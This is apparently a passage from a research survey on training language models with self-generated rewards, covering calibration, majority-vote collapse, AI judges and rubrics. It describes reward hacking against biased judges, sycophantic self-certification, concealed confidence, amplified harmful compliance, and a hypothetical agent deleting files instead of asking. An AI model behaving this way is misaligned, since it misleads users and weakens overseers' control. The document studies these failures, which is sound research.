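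In the small network, seven of eight runs collapsed without the bonus, and none of 24 did with a $\beta$ of 0.5 or more. But even with the bonus, accuracy fell from 82% before training to about 50%, which is chance. The network split its answers evenly between plus and minus, but it followed a pattern unrelated to the task, because blocking one shared preference had let another grow. Most real tasks would pose a further difficulty, since nobody knows in advance how the right answers to a set of maths problems should be distributed.

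**Better preparation before reinforcement learning** is the most promising of these remedies, but it also relies the most on gold solutions. Rahman and colleagues continued the pretraining of Llama-3.2-3B on about 52 billion tokens of mathematical text, then fine-tuned it on 43,500 worked solutions with explicit reasoning. Majority voting then produced substantial gains on MATH-500, AMC and a set of science problems, while the standard instruction-tuned version stayed flat or got worse. Fine-tuning on the same problems without the reasoning did not work. The researchers used only worked solutions whose final answers were correct, so the method still depended on tens of thousands of checked answers.

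## Overconfidence and the amplification of bad behaviour

Falling accuracy is the clearest sign of collapse, but a model can become less trustworthy while its accuracy stays the same. People decide which answers to check partly by how sure the model seems, so a model that sounds equally sure of everything makes its mistakes harder to spot. Training on a model's own preferences can also strengthen behaviours that have little to do with accuracy, such as refusing requests or complying with harmful ones.

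### Confidence, calibration, correctness and honesty

*Confidence* is the probability a model gives its answer, either through its token probabilities or as a stated percentage. *Correctness* is whether the answer is right. *Calibration* is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right across many answers. If a calibrated model gives a set of answers 70% confidence, 70% of them are right. *Honesty* is whether a model's statements match what it internally treats as true.

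Any one of these can fail while the others hold. A model asked for another word for "big" may spread its probability over "large", "huge" and "enormous", so its token-level confidence is low although every answer is right. A model that gets 80 of 100 questions right and sincerely reports 99% confidence on each is mostly correct and honest but poorly calibrated. One that gets 20 right and sincerely reports 20% on each is calibrated and honest but mostly wrong. A model could also get 60 right, be able to tell internally which 60 they are, and still report 60% on all 100. Its reports would be perfectly calibrated, but it would be concealing which answers are right.

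Researchers usually measure calibration with the *expected calibration error* (ECE). They sort $N$ answers into groups $B_m$ by confidence and compare each group's accuracy with its average confidence:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

*Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a model that gives every answer a confidence equal to its overall accuracy has an ECE of zero, but its confidence scores don't help a user decide which answers to accept. Researchers therefore also measure *separation*, often with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

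### Why confidence cannot be its own standard

If the reward is the confidence $q$ that a model states, the model maximizes its reward by reporting 100%, whatever its answer. Token-based rewards such as self-certainty are harder to raise than a stated number, but they also increase with confidence, whether or not it is justified.

The *Brier score* removes this incentive by charging the model the squared difference between its confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the model is right with probability $p$, its expected penalty is

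$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = (q-p)^2 + p(1-p).$$

Only the first term on the right depends on the reported confidence $q$, and it is zero when $q = p$. A model that is right 60% of the time therefore gets its lowest expected penalty, 0.24, by reporting 60%, compared with 0.40 if it reports 100%.

But computing the penalty requires knowing which answers were right. *Position* (2026), which argues for training language models to be self-consistent, treats calibration as an exception among its examples because the model cannot compute the outcomes itself. If majority votes replaced the outcomes, the model would learn to report how often its answers agree, rather than how often they are right. When 90% of its answers to a question make the same mistake, the best report would be 90%, and it would approach 100% as training made the answers more uniform.

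### Rewarding calibration

Gold answers alone do not produce good calibration. According to *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026), base models are reasonably calibrated on multiple-choice questions, but instruction tuning and RLHF make their calibration worse. Most benchmarks also give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, as does an ordinary correctness reward, so guessing is the better strategy.

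Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, address this with Reinforcement Learning with Calibration Rewards (RLCR). The model gives an answer and a confidence, and its reward is

$$r = c - (q-c)^2,$$

where $c$ is 1 if the answer matches the gold answer and 0 otherwise. An answer that is right with probability $p$ earns $p^2$ on average if the model reports $q = p$, so the model gains by choosing the answer most likely to be right and reporting its chances accurately.

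The correctness term matters because a model could otherwise earn a perfect Brier score by giving an answer that is sure to be wrong and stating 0% confidence. The choice of penalty matters too. With a logarithmic penalty instead of the squared one, an answer with a 50% chance of being right would earn 0.5 − 0.69, or −0.19, on average, while the wrong answer with 0% confidence would earn 0.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on a modified version of HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the relevant paragraphs, so that the model often lacked the information it needed. They also tested it on six other datasets:

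| Training | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | ECE on other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 |

The model trained with the correctness reward has an ECE of 0.37, equal to its error rate, and an AUROC of 0.50. A model that reported 100% confidence on every question would produce exactly these figures. Its calibration improved on HotpotQA only because it was right more often, and got worse on the other datasets, where accuracy barely changed. The model trained with RLCR was about one point less accurate on HotpotQA, but its calibration error there was nearly zero. Its ECE of 0.21 on the other datasets is still large.

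GRPO complicates this kind of training because every token in a response shares one advantage. Under RLCR, a right answer with a stated confidence of 10% receives a reward of 0.19, while a wrong answer with the same confidence receives −0.01, so the update favours the confidence report that is less accurate. *Blockwise Advantage Estimation for Multi-Objective RL with Verifiable Rewards* (Pavlenko, Golubev et al., 2026) gives the confidence report its own advantage, comparing it only with reports on answers that had the same outcome. This method performs about as well as RLCR without combining correctness and calibration in a single reward.

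Better calibration does not guarantee that a model's confidence will better separate correct answers from incorrect ones. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) finds that RLCR and two related methods improved the Brier score and ECE during training but worsened AUROC. The models used few distinct confidence values for each question, so training had few alternatives to select from. Fine-tuning the models to use a wider range before this training improved all three measures.

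### Calibration without gold answers

RLCR needs a gold answer for every training question. In *Self-Calibrating Language Models via Test-Time Discriminative Distillation*, Hedna, Strich and colleagues (2026) try to do without gold answers. Their method, SECL, asks a frozen copy of the model whether an answer is true, and compares the probability it gives to "True" with the probability it gives to "True" for alternative answers. SECL then moves the model's stated confidence part of the way towards the result. Unlike a confidence reward, this can lower confidence as well as raise it.

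On 2,000 questions about mathematics, science, general knowledge and popular misconceptions, SECL reduced the ECE of Llama-3.2-3B from 0.170 to 0.050. Using agreement among ten answers as the target instead raised the ECE to 0.432, far worse than without training. The model had learned to report how consistent its answers were, but it often gave the same wrong answer repeatedly.

A model can therefore improve its calibration without gold answers if it already has a better-calibrated signal to learn from. Hedna and colleagues selected four models that had such a signal. In Qwen2.5-3B, the self-check was worse than the stated confidence, and SECL brought no improvement. Finding out whether a model has a suitable signal requires labelled questions. SECL also worsened separation in three of the four models, including Phi-3.5-Mini, whose AUROC fell from 0.600 to 0.521.

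*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* reports that instruction-tuned models are significantly more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer from a user, which is another reason for caution about self-checks.

### Calibration before and after internal feedback

The most direct measurements for a confidence reward come from van Niekerk, Vukovic and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Training Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from Self-Feedback*, the paper that proposed RLSF. A frozen model writes ten responses to each prompt, and RLSF ranks them by the probability disparity of their final answers. The researchers used these rankings in two ways. In one, they trained a reward model and then the policy with PPO. In the other, they trained the policy directly on the rankings with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which needs no reward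 model. The ECE, in percentage points, was:

| Model | Test | Before | PPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | CommonsenseQA | 25.1 | 19.6 | 30.9 |
| Gemma 2 2B | ARC Easy | 16.1 | 5.1 | 18.8 |
| Gemma 2 2B | MultiArith | 7.4 | 7.8 | 10.5 |
| Gemma 2 2B | GSM8K | 12.2 | 12.5 | 17.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | MultiArith | 20.8 | 18.4 | 25.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | GSM8K | 42.9 | 41.9 | 38.2 |

Rewarding confidence does not always make a model overconfident. PPO and DPO used the same kind of confidence rankings, but PPO improved calibration in four of the six cases, while DPO worsened it in five.

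The two largest improvements have different explanations. Phi-2's accuracy rose by 6.7 points, which alone could account for its 5.5-point drop in ECE if the model was already overconfident. Gemma's accuracy on ARC Easy, a set of school science questions, stayed at 97%. A model that is wrong only 3% of the time cannot be overconfident by 16 points on average, so Gemma must have been underconfident, and training it to be surer brought its confidence closer to its accuracy. The same training would worsen the calibration of a model that was already overconfident. RLSF took its rankings from a frozen model, so these results do not show what happens when a model keeps scoring itself as it changes.

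*Beyond Accuracy* (2025) tested three methods by which models improve on their own outputs and found that overconfidence grew with each iteration. Recalibrating the model afterwards removed much of the error.

In *Temperature, Not Knowledge*, Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque (2026) separate two changes that a single calibration score would combine. They fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B on its own answers to 3,000 trivia questions, five times in a row, without reinforcement learning. Accuracy on a separate multiple-choice test barely changed, from 57.3% to 56.7%. AUROC, which measures how well confidence distinguishes right answers from wrong ones, also barely changed. But the model's average confidence, which they had first adjusted to match its accuracy, ended 4.9 points too high. Accuracy fell from 86.7% to 80.0% among the fifth of answers it was most confident in, which a user would be least likely to check.

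Rescaling the model's probabilities to restore their original entropy corrected most of the overconfidence. This needed no new labels, although some had been needed to fit the starting point. Rescaling cannot in general fix the order in which a model ranks its answers, so the extra mistakes near the top of the ranking are harder to remove.

Sumit and colleagues also show that self-training need not make a model more confident. If a model $p_\theta$ trains on answers $y$ drawn exactly from its own distribution, the expected update is zero:

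$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y)\big] = \nabla_\theta \sum_y p_\theta(y) = 0$$

Their usual procedure broke this condition by training on each answer twice and excluding unlikely tokens when sampling. When they did neither, entropy stayed flat for five rounds, though they ran this version only once. A confidence or majority-vote reward breaks the condition by design, because it gives some of the model's answers more weight than others.

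### Two tests of separation

Two studies reach opposite conclusions about whether a model's self-certainty remains informative after training on it. On MATH500, Zhao and colleagues found that their Intuitor model, trained on self-certainty, was more confident overall than the model trained on gold answers, but its confidence also separated right answers from wrong ones better. They take this as evidence that Intuitor had not learned to hack its reward. Jin and colleagues ran the same kind of comparison on LiveCodeBench, with eight programs per problem, and found that the model trained on real tests separated correct programs from incorrect ones better than the model trained on self-certainty. Models trained on the other three confidence rewards also did worse than the one trained on real tests.

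Both studies compare one trained model with another, so neither shows how much separation the starting model had. The models were also at different stages of training. Zhao and colleagues' main runs were short and used a KL penalty, while Jin and colleagues trained without one and tested their models after collapse. Self-certainty could well remain informative early in training and become uninformative later, but showing that would take repeated tests during one run.

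Both tests are also flawed because they pool answers to different problems, whereas GRPO compares answers to the same problem. Suppose a model answers an easy problem ten times, with nine right, and a hard problem ten times, with one right. It is more confident in every answer to the easy problem than in any answer to the hard one, but within each problem it is most confident in its wrong answers. When the ten right answers are pooled and compared with the ten wrong ones, the model is more confident in the right answer in 81 of the 100 pairs, but a confidence reward would still reinforce a wrong answer on both problems.

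Pooled separation is useful to someone deciding which answers to trust, but it says little about whether confidence is a good reward.

### Detectors that rely on uncertainty

Some tools for detecting hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) look for disagreement among the model's answers. A common measure of this disagreement is semantic entropy, which EMPO trains a model to lower. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) describes a high value as a sign that the model is uncertain between incompatible answers. *HalluScan* (2026), a benchmark of such methods, interprets a low value as suggesting that the answer has a factual basis.

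Training on agreement weakens that inference. Suppose ten answers to a question fall into groups of four, three, two and one, for a semantic entropy of 1.28. If the largest group is wrong and training makes all ten answers match it, the entropy falls to zero. The detector would have flagged the question before training but would now pass it, although the most common answer is still the same wrong one. Hedna and colleagues note that sampling-based detectors already fail when a model is consistently wrong, and a majority-vote reward makes consistent errors more common.

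Reinforcement learning with gold answers may cause some of the same problems. *BODHI* (2026) sampled 128 continuations from each of 200 partly completed solutions and found that the continuations varied less in meaning when the model had been trained by reinforcement learning. Some of that loss is desirable, because a better model stops producing invalid continuations. Training with gold answers at least tends to remove wrong answers, whereas training on a vote can remove correct answers because they are unpopular.

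A detector can also fail just because its threshold is out of date. Damani and colleagues measured the token probabilities that the correctness-trained model gave its answers. On HotpotQA, these probabilities had an ECE of 0.36, but their AUROC of 0.72 was the highest of any method, so a user with some labelled examples could set a new threshold and still catch many errors. On mathematics, the same measure had an AUROC of 0.52 after training, and no threshold would have made it useful. None of these studies tests a detector before and after training on internal feedback, so the size of the problem is uncertain.

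### Amplifying refusal and compliance

A majority-vote reward is calculated without checking whether an answer is true, so in principle it can reinforce any common behaviour. Khattar, Rashid and colleagues (2026) tested this for safety-related behaviour in *Amplification Effects in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*. They applied Zuo and colleagues' method to five small instruction-tuned models from the Qwen and Llama families, mixing competition maths problems with harmful requests written to get past a model's refusals. They then measured how often each model complied with similar requests it had not seen in training.

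They conclude that voting strengthens whichever behaviour is already dominant, refusal in some cases and harmful compliance in others. Their results support this much better for refusal than for harmful compliance. Across five models and three collections of requests, harmful compliance fell in 13 of 15 cases, stayed the same in one and rose in one. Compliance was dominant at the start in only three cases. It rose in one of them, from 82% to 94%, and fell in the other two, from 90% to 88% and from 74% to zero.

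Khattar and colleagues attribute the imbalance to the program taking the end of each response as the answer to vote on. Refusals tend to end in the same stock phrases, while harmful responses end in many different ways. If 47 of 64 responses comply but each ends differently, and the other 17 end with the same apology, the apology wins the vote. Training therefore amplifies whatever the program most often counts as the same answer, which may not be what the model most often does.

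Training on the maths problems alone usually had little effect on compliance with harmful requests. Adding harmless instructions increased this compliance in the three models for which the researchers plot results. They suggest that rewarding a model for following instructions made it more willing to follow harmful ones too. They also found that deliberately constructed prompts could increase compliance in a model that usually refused. An operator who trains a model on whatever users send would therefore give those users some influence over its later behaviour.

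Although refusals increased, accuracy on the maths problems ended between 1.5 and 14 percentage points lower in all 15 cases than it did after training without harmful requests. One Llama model's accuracy fell to zero. Another often wrote that a question was a classic problem whose answer was 0, similar to the constant answers seen in collapse. A model that gives useless responses also complies with fewer harmful requests, so part of the apparent gain in safety may be a loss of ability.

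Van Niekerk and colleagues report a milder result for a confidence reward. When they trained a model on maths or general-knowledge questions, a GPT-4o judge preferred its responses to safety-related prompts about half the time, which they interpret as evidence that the training did not amplify bias. Training on the safety prompts themselves raised that figure to 63% and strengthened the model's cautious tendencies. They still warn that repeated training without outside checks could make a model drift from what people want and produce confident but sycophantic reasoning.

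### Is this wireheading?

*Wireheading* means that an agent raises its reward by interfering with the reward's source instead of doing the task. Comparing internal feedback to wireheading assumes that the reward comes from the model's own parameters, that training changes those parameters, and that the reward can rise without better answers. All three are true of the confidence rewards that caused collapse.

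A wireheading agent is usually assumed to understand where its reward comes from and to act to control it, but collapse requires no such understanding. The training algorithm reinforces whichever rollouts score higher, and some score higher for bad reasons. A developer, not the model, chooses the objective and decides when to stop training. These experiments give no evidence that a model tried to protect its reward or prolong its training.

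How the algorithm uses the reward also matters. GRPO treats each score as a fixed number and changes the probability of the response that earned it. A more direct method adjusts the parameters to raise self-certainty itself. When Zhao and colleagues tried that, the model hacked the reward and its performance collapsed, while their GRPO version trained reliably. GRPO therefore weakens the model's influence over its own reward but does not remove it, since later training runs with the same kind of reward also collapsed.

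The comparison describes the feedback loop reasonably well, but not any motive the model might have. It would be more worrying if a model understood how its developers computed the reward and could plan around that.

### Entrenched misconceptions

A less dramatic argument is that internal feedback will make a model's false beliefs harder to correct. This holds only if the model prefers a false answer, the reward favours that answer, and later training has trouble reversing the change. The theorem on majority votes supports the first step, from preference to reinforcement, at least when a model trains on a single problem. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that most earlier work treats wrong labels as a fixed fault, although they can get worse during training.

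Whether the damage lasts depends on the remedy. If the right answer has a probability of 20%, a group of 16 rollouts contains it at least once 97% of the time. If training on votes has reduced that probability to 1%, a group contains it only 15% of the time. Reinforcement learning with gold answers would then rarely have a correct response to reward, although supervised fine-tuning could still supply one. A misconception is therefore hard to remove mainly when nobody has noticed it, and it is hard to notice when the model gives the same wrong answer every time.

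The argument is stronger for a false belief that affects many questions in the same way than for isolated reasoning mistakes, which training on other problems can correct.

### Uncertainty and the off switch

A final argument concerns human control. *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), by researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, analyses a robot that can act, switch itself off, or let a person decide whether it should proceed. Let $U$ be the value of the action to the person, which the robot does not know. Acting is worth $\mathbb{E}[U]$ and switching off is worth 0. If the person knows $U$ and allows the action only when it is positive, deferring is worth

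$$\mathbb{E}[\max(U,0)] \geq \max(\mathbb{E}[U],\,0).$$

Suppose the robot thinks there is a 60% chance that the action is worth 10 and a 40% chance that it is worth −10. Acting has an expected value of 2, but deferring has an expected value of 6, because the person will stop the action if it would do harm. If the robot is certain that the action is worth 10, deferring gains it nothing.

The result linking a robot's uncertainty to its willingness to defer concerns uncertainty about what a person wants, while a confidence reward reduces uncertainty about the next token or the final answer. The result therefore doesn't show that training a model to be more confident will make it less willing to defer. A model can be nearly certain of the next word in a request for clarification and still represent the user's wishes as unclear. It can also be uncertain how to word a plan that it will carry out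 regardless. The result further assumes that the robot is trying to maximise value for the person and that the person judges the action well, and nothing in a self-certainty or majority-vote reward implies either assumption.

Internal feedback could still reduce deference in another way. Suppose a user asks an agent to tidy a folder without saying which files matter. In nine of 16 rollouts the agent deletes the old files, and in seven it asks first. If the program counts the nine deletions as the same answer, a majority vote rewards them and makes asking less likely, although the user's wishes are still unclear. If the deletions all differ and the questions share a standard wording, the vote could favour asking instead. Khattar and colleagues' results on refusals make both outcomes plausible, but refusing is different from asking for clarification, and an agent could get better at refusing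 while it stops asking.

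## Judges, rubrics and written principles

Confidence and voting rewards suit questions with short answers. Two replies to a worried patient rarely match closely enough for a vote, and a model can be confident in the wording of a reply that doesn't help the patient. For open-ended tasks like this, developers usually have a model, called a judge, read each response and give it a score, which they use as the reward.

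### Where human judgement enters

A *learned reward model*, the kind used in RLHF, is a network that outputs a single number. Developers train it on human comparisons of responses, and it is hard to tell afterwards what it has learned to score highly. A *prompted AI judge* is an ordinary language model that a developer prompts for a verdict, such as a score from 1 to 10. Both the prompt and the human preferences used in the judge's own training shape the verdict.

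A *rubric* is a weighted list of checkable criteria, usually written for one prompt. Experts can write the criteria, or they can write a reference answer from which a model derives them. A *constitution* is a set of general principles that apply to every prompt, such as a rule to prefer the less harmful response. People write the principles, and a model works out what they imply in each case. Both rubrics and constitutions need a judge to score responses against them.

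Bai and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the constitution, a list of written principles, in *Constitutional AI* (2022). A model criticised and rewrote its own responses according to these principles. It then chose between pairs of responses, and its choices replaced human labels for harmlessness, but not for helpfulness. Yuan and colleagues at Meta went further in *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), where one model wrote responses, marked them out of five, trained on its own preferences and repeated the process. Its win rate in automated comparisons rose each round, but its responses also got longer.

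### A medical answer scored on four criteria

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, turn a rubric into a reward by adding up the weights of the criteria a response meets:

$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

where $w_j$ is the weight of criterion $j$, and $c_j$ is 1 if the judge finds that the response meets it and 0 otherwise.

One question in their medical dataset concerns a 65 kg patient with severe acidosis, a dangerous excess of acid in the blood. A formula gives a total bicarbonate dose of 780 milliequivalents (mEq), but the reference answer recommends only about 150 mEq over the first four hours, because correcting the acidity too fast can cause harm. The table uses four criteria from the rubric, with the weights that the researchers gave to essential, important and optional items. The four responses are invented:

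| Criterion | Weight | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the formula | 1.0 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Recommends about 150 mEq | 1.0 | yes | yes | no | no |
| Explains why the first dose is partial | 0.7 | yes | no | no | no |
| Notes that the acidosis is severe | 0.3 | no | no | yes | no |
| **Reward** | | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.43 | 0.33 |
| **Advantage** | | 1.44 | 0.38 | −0.68 | −1.14 |

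GRPO makes A and B more likely and the other two less likely, which is the right outcome because only A and B recommend the safe dose.

Suppose a much longer response replaces D. It meets all four criteria among several paragraphs of background, but adds that if the patient does not improve quickly, the remaining 630 mEq can safely be given at once. This response receives a reward of 1.00 and the highest advantage in the group, 1.14. The advantage of A falls to 0.68, and that of B, which is brief and safe, falls to −0.38. Following the longer response could cause the harm that the smaller dose is meant to avoid. The judge still scored it correctly, because none of the criteria covers the extra advice.

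A criterion against that advice would fix this case, but someone has to think of it first. When Gunjal and colleagues removed all the criteria that described pitfalls, the trained model's score on a medical benchmark stayed at 37.2%. They suggest that useful pitfall criteria are hard for a model to write because it must anticipate which mistakes the policy will make.

### Results of training on rubrics

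Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO, using GPT-4o-mini as the judge and 16 responses per prompt. They tested it on 1,000 medical conversations from HealthBench, which scores responses against criteria written by physicians:

| Reward used in training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Mark from 1 to 10, no rubric | 23.9% |
| Mark from 1 to 10, compared with a reference answer | 31.7% |
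| Model-written rubric, no reference answer | 32.0% |
| Model-written rubric, based on a reference answer | 35.9% |
| Human-written rubric | 34.8% |

In the three rubric rows, the judge read the whole rubric and gave a single score. This worked better overall than adding up separate scores with fixed weights.

A rubric written without a reference answer gave about two-thirds of the gain from the best rubric. Even rubrics from the small Qwen-7B-Instruct produced a score of 31.9%. This is good evidence that a rubric can be useful without a reference answer, although a stronger outside model still applied it. The paper also states that its weakest rubric method significantly beat comparison with a reference answer, but a difference of 0.3 points on 1,000 prompts is too small to support that.

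A more serious problem is that GPT-4o-mini also graded the paper's main evaluations, so a policy that had learned to exploit that judge's errors would have scored higher on HealthBench too. On GPQA, where the answers are multiple-choice, training with rubrics beat training on marks given without a rubric by up to 7% (relative), compared with up to 31% on HealthBench. Some of the improvement is therefore real, but the 31% figure may overstate it.

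Judges of every size that Gunjal and colleagues tested were better at telling a practitioner-approved answer from a deliberately damaged copy when they had a rubric, and the smallest judges improved most. *DR Tulu* (2025), which trains models to write research reports, likewise argues that concrete rubric items leave less room for a judge's biases. *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns, however, that a model writing criteria from memory tends to produce ones that check only whether a response is clear and coherent, so its method has the model gather outside evidence first.

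Rubrics can also supplement automatic checks. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes work in which combining verifiable rewards for closed problems with rubric rewards for open-ended ones worked better than using either alone.

### Kimi K2 and DeepSeek

Large developers have used such rewards in models they released. The *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025) describes how the Chinese company Moonshot had its model judge its own responses to tasks such as creative writing:

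1. Supervised fine-tuning on preference data gives the model some initial skill as a critic.
2. The model writes several responses to a prompt.
3. Acting as the critic, it compares the responses in pairs against written rubrics and ranks them.
4. The ranking provides the reward, while responses to tasks with verifiable rewards keep updating the critic.

The final step is meant to keep the critic accurate as the policy changes. A critic that prefers a wrong solution to a maths problem gets corrected, and Moonshot expects the improvement to carry over to subjective tasks. Such transfer is plausible for careful reading and logical consistency, but less so for taste or for medical facts that never come up in the verifiable tasks.

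In July 2025, K2 ranked fifth overall and first among open models on LMSYS Arena, a leaderboard based on users' blind votes. K2 could not have earned those votes by fooling an AI judge. However, the ranking reflects all of K2's training, not just the self-critique reward.

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a similar approach, in which the model's own verdicts, combined by voting, serve as feedback on open-ended questions. On RewardBench, which tests whether a judge can pick the better of two responses, V3 scored 87.0% with one verdict and 89.6% with a vote of six. Most of the gain came in reasoning and difficult chat. Voting reduces some of the chance variation between verdicts, but a preference that all six share would remain.

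DeepSeek developed *generative reward models*, which write an assessment in words before giving a score. *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (2025) trained a 27B model to write principles for each prompt and use them to critique the responses. Sampling several sets of principles and critiques, then voting on the scores, worked better than using a larger judge in comparisons with models of up to 671B parameters.

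*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports using a generative reward model with a separate rubric for each prompt on general tasks, and rule-based rewards for reasoning and agent tasks. DeepSeek trained the model on all of these tasks in a single reinforcement learning stage that lasted thousands of steps. For *DeepSeek-R1*, the company had used its learned preference reward only in the last 400 steps because it feared reward hacking, so it evidently trusts the newer rewards more.

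The data company Kili Technology says that DeepSeek replaced scalar reward models with a generative model for DeepSeek-V4 on tasks that are hard to verify. It says this reduces the need for human annotation but still requires rubric-guided data. BestHub's *Why DeepSeek‑V4 Took Twice as Long* reports that a single network learns to write and assess responses together.

### Self-play without a judge

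Some researchers would rather remove the judge altogether. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *G-Zero*, argue that a judge limits how good the policy can become and gives it something to exploit. Their method, from the lead researcher of R-Zero, also uses two copies of a model. A Proposer writes a request and a short hint, and a Generator answers the request without the hint. The Proposer's reward depends on how much the hint would have changed that answer:

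$$\delta = \frac{\log \pi_G(a \mid q) - \log \pi_G(a \mid q, h)}{T}$$

Here $q$ is the request, $h$ the hint, $a$ the answer and $T$ the number of tokens in the answer. If those tokens have an average log-probability of −0.5 without the hint and −0.7 with it, then $\delta$ is 0.2. Penalties discourage long hints and repetitive requests.

The Generator then answers each request with and without the hint, and is trained with DPO to prefer the answer written with the hint. Huang and colleagues keep only the pairs in the lower half of the $\delta$ range, partly because a very large change may mean the hint revealed the answer.

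After two rounds, the average score of Qwen3-8B-Base on seven measures of chat, instruction following and mathematics rose from 34.0% to 35.4%, and that of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct rose from 42.8% to 43.9%. The largest gain in chat was the Llama model's win rate on AlpacaEval, which rose from 24.1% to 27.9%. The Qwen model's win rate fell from 8.9% to 8.5%. The method trains without an AI judge, but the AlpacaEval scores used to evaluate it came from one.

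These gains are small, and the reward measures only how much a hint changes an answer, not whether it improves it. A hint that the remaining bicarbonate is safe to give at once could raise $\delta$ as much as a warning against it, and the Generator would then learn to produce the dangerous answer. The paper's theoretical guarantee assumes that hinted answers are usually better. This is reasonable when the Proposer's hint supplies useful information that the Generator would otherwise leave out, but both start as the same model and share its factual errors.

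### Biases that training can exploit

AI judges tend to favour long responses, a confident tone and writing like their own. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models a judge's score as

$$J = r_{\text{true}} + B + \epsilon,$$

where $r_{\text{true}}$ is the true quality, $B$ the combined effect of the judge's biases and $\epsilon$ random noise. Besides verbosity, its examples of bias include sycophancy and self-certification, in which a response vouches for its own quality.

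A judge's bias, such as a preference for long responses, affects many prompts in the same way, so it does not average out as noise mostly does. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) argues that post-training tolerates erroneous rewards, which is plausible when the errors are noise. It also acknowledges that rubric rewards depend strongly on the verifier's quality.

A judge's bias can be very specific. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes an optimiser that rewrote a model's prompts to raise a judge's scores. The judge gave extra weight to certain keywords, so the optimiser's prompts made the model begin every explanation with boilerplate full of them. The developers had tuned the judge until it agreed with human labels 80% of the time on 15 code repositories, but agreement was only 51.9% on the full set of 54.

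Rules can remove some of these incentives. Moonshot's rubrics forbid K2 to open with praise for the user or to explain why its response is good, which directly addresses sycophancy and self-certification. But they also penalise hedges such as "I might be wrong" and reward a single clear recommendation. Moonshot acknowledges that this may lead K2 to overstate its certainty. A judge can therefore make a model sound overconfident without using its token probabilities.

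Using several judges from different developers should reduce the effect of any one judge's bias toward its own style, but it does less to reduce the effect of biases that all the judges share.

### Optimising against a fixed judge

In Gao, Schulman and Hilton's 2023 experiments, a large reward model stood in for human judgement and labelled the data used to train smaller reward models. As policies trained against the smaller models, the reward from those models kept rising, but true quality, as scored by the large model, peaked and then fell.

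Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) report the most detailed recent measurements in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. Like Gunjal and colleagues, they work at Scale AI, a company that supplies training data. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions, with either GPT-4o-mini or the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 then graded the same responses against the same rubrics.

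Before training, GPT-4o-mini wrongly credited about 10% of the medical criteria and 20% of the science criteria, by the panel's majority verdict. Mahmoud and colleagues then looked at which criteria the policy newly satisfied every 25 steps, and calculated the share that all three panel members rejected:

| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 39%, rising to 65% | 63%, rising to 75% |
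| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

A rising share alone does not prove that the policy was exploiting the judge more, because mistakes will also make up more of the new credits if real improvements become rarer while the judge's error rate stays the same. However, the HealthBench scores are separate evidence of harm. The score of the model trained with the weaker judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the model trained with the stronger judge was still improving at the end.

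The weaker judge's most common mistake, about a third of the total, was to accept a response that met only part of a criterion. For example, if a criterion asked for a dose and the reason for it, the judge might accept the dose alone. The stronger judge made about one-seventh as many mistakes, but each type made up nearly the same share of the total.

Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the medical experiment with 14B and 32B policies and found much the same pattern, with the share of wrong credits starting near 39% and rising by about 25 points. The judge's accuracy mattered far more than the policy's size across these sizes. The experiment provides little evidence about whether a policy with more subject knowledge than its judge would find more ways to fool it, since GPT-4o-mini is hardly less knowledgeable than these models.

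They also found a way to detect the peak without a stronger judge. They show the policy the rubric, have it write ten responses, and measure how much less likely those responses are without the rubric. As the policy learns to meet the rubric without being shown it, the difference shrinks. This measure tracked the panel's scores closely, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97, and reached its best value within 100 steps of the panel's peak in every run. The model's own probabilities can therefore be a useful warning sign, but Mahmoud and colleagues didn't use them as a reward, and there is no reason to think the measure would stay accurate if they had.

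### Good judges and incomplete rubrics

A stronger judge does not prevent padded answers like the one about bicarbonate. The three panel members preferred the policy trained on medicine with the stronger judge to its starting model on 85.8% of prompts when they applied the rubrics, but they preferred the starting model on 78.4% when they compared the responses without a rubric. On seven-point scales, training raised completeness by 1.07 but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

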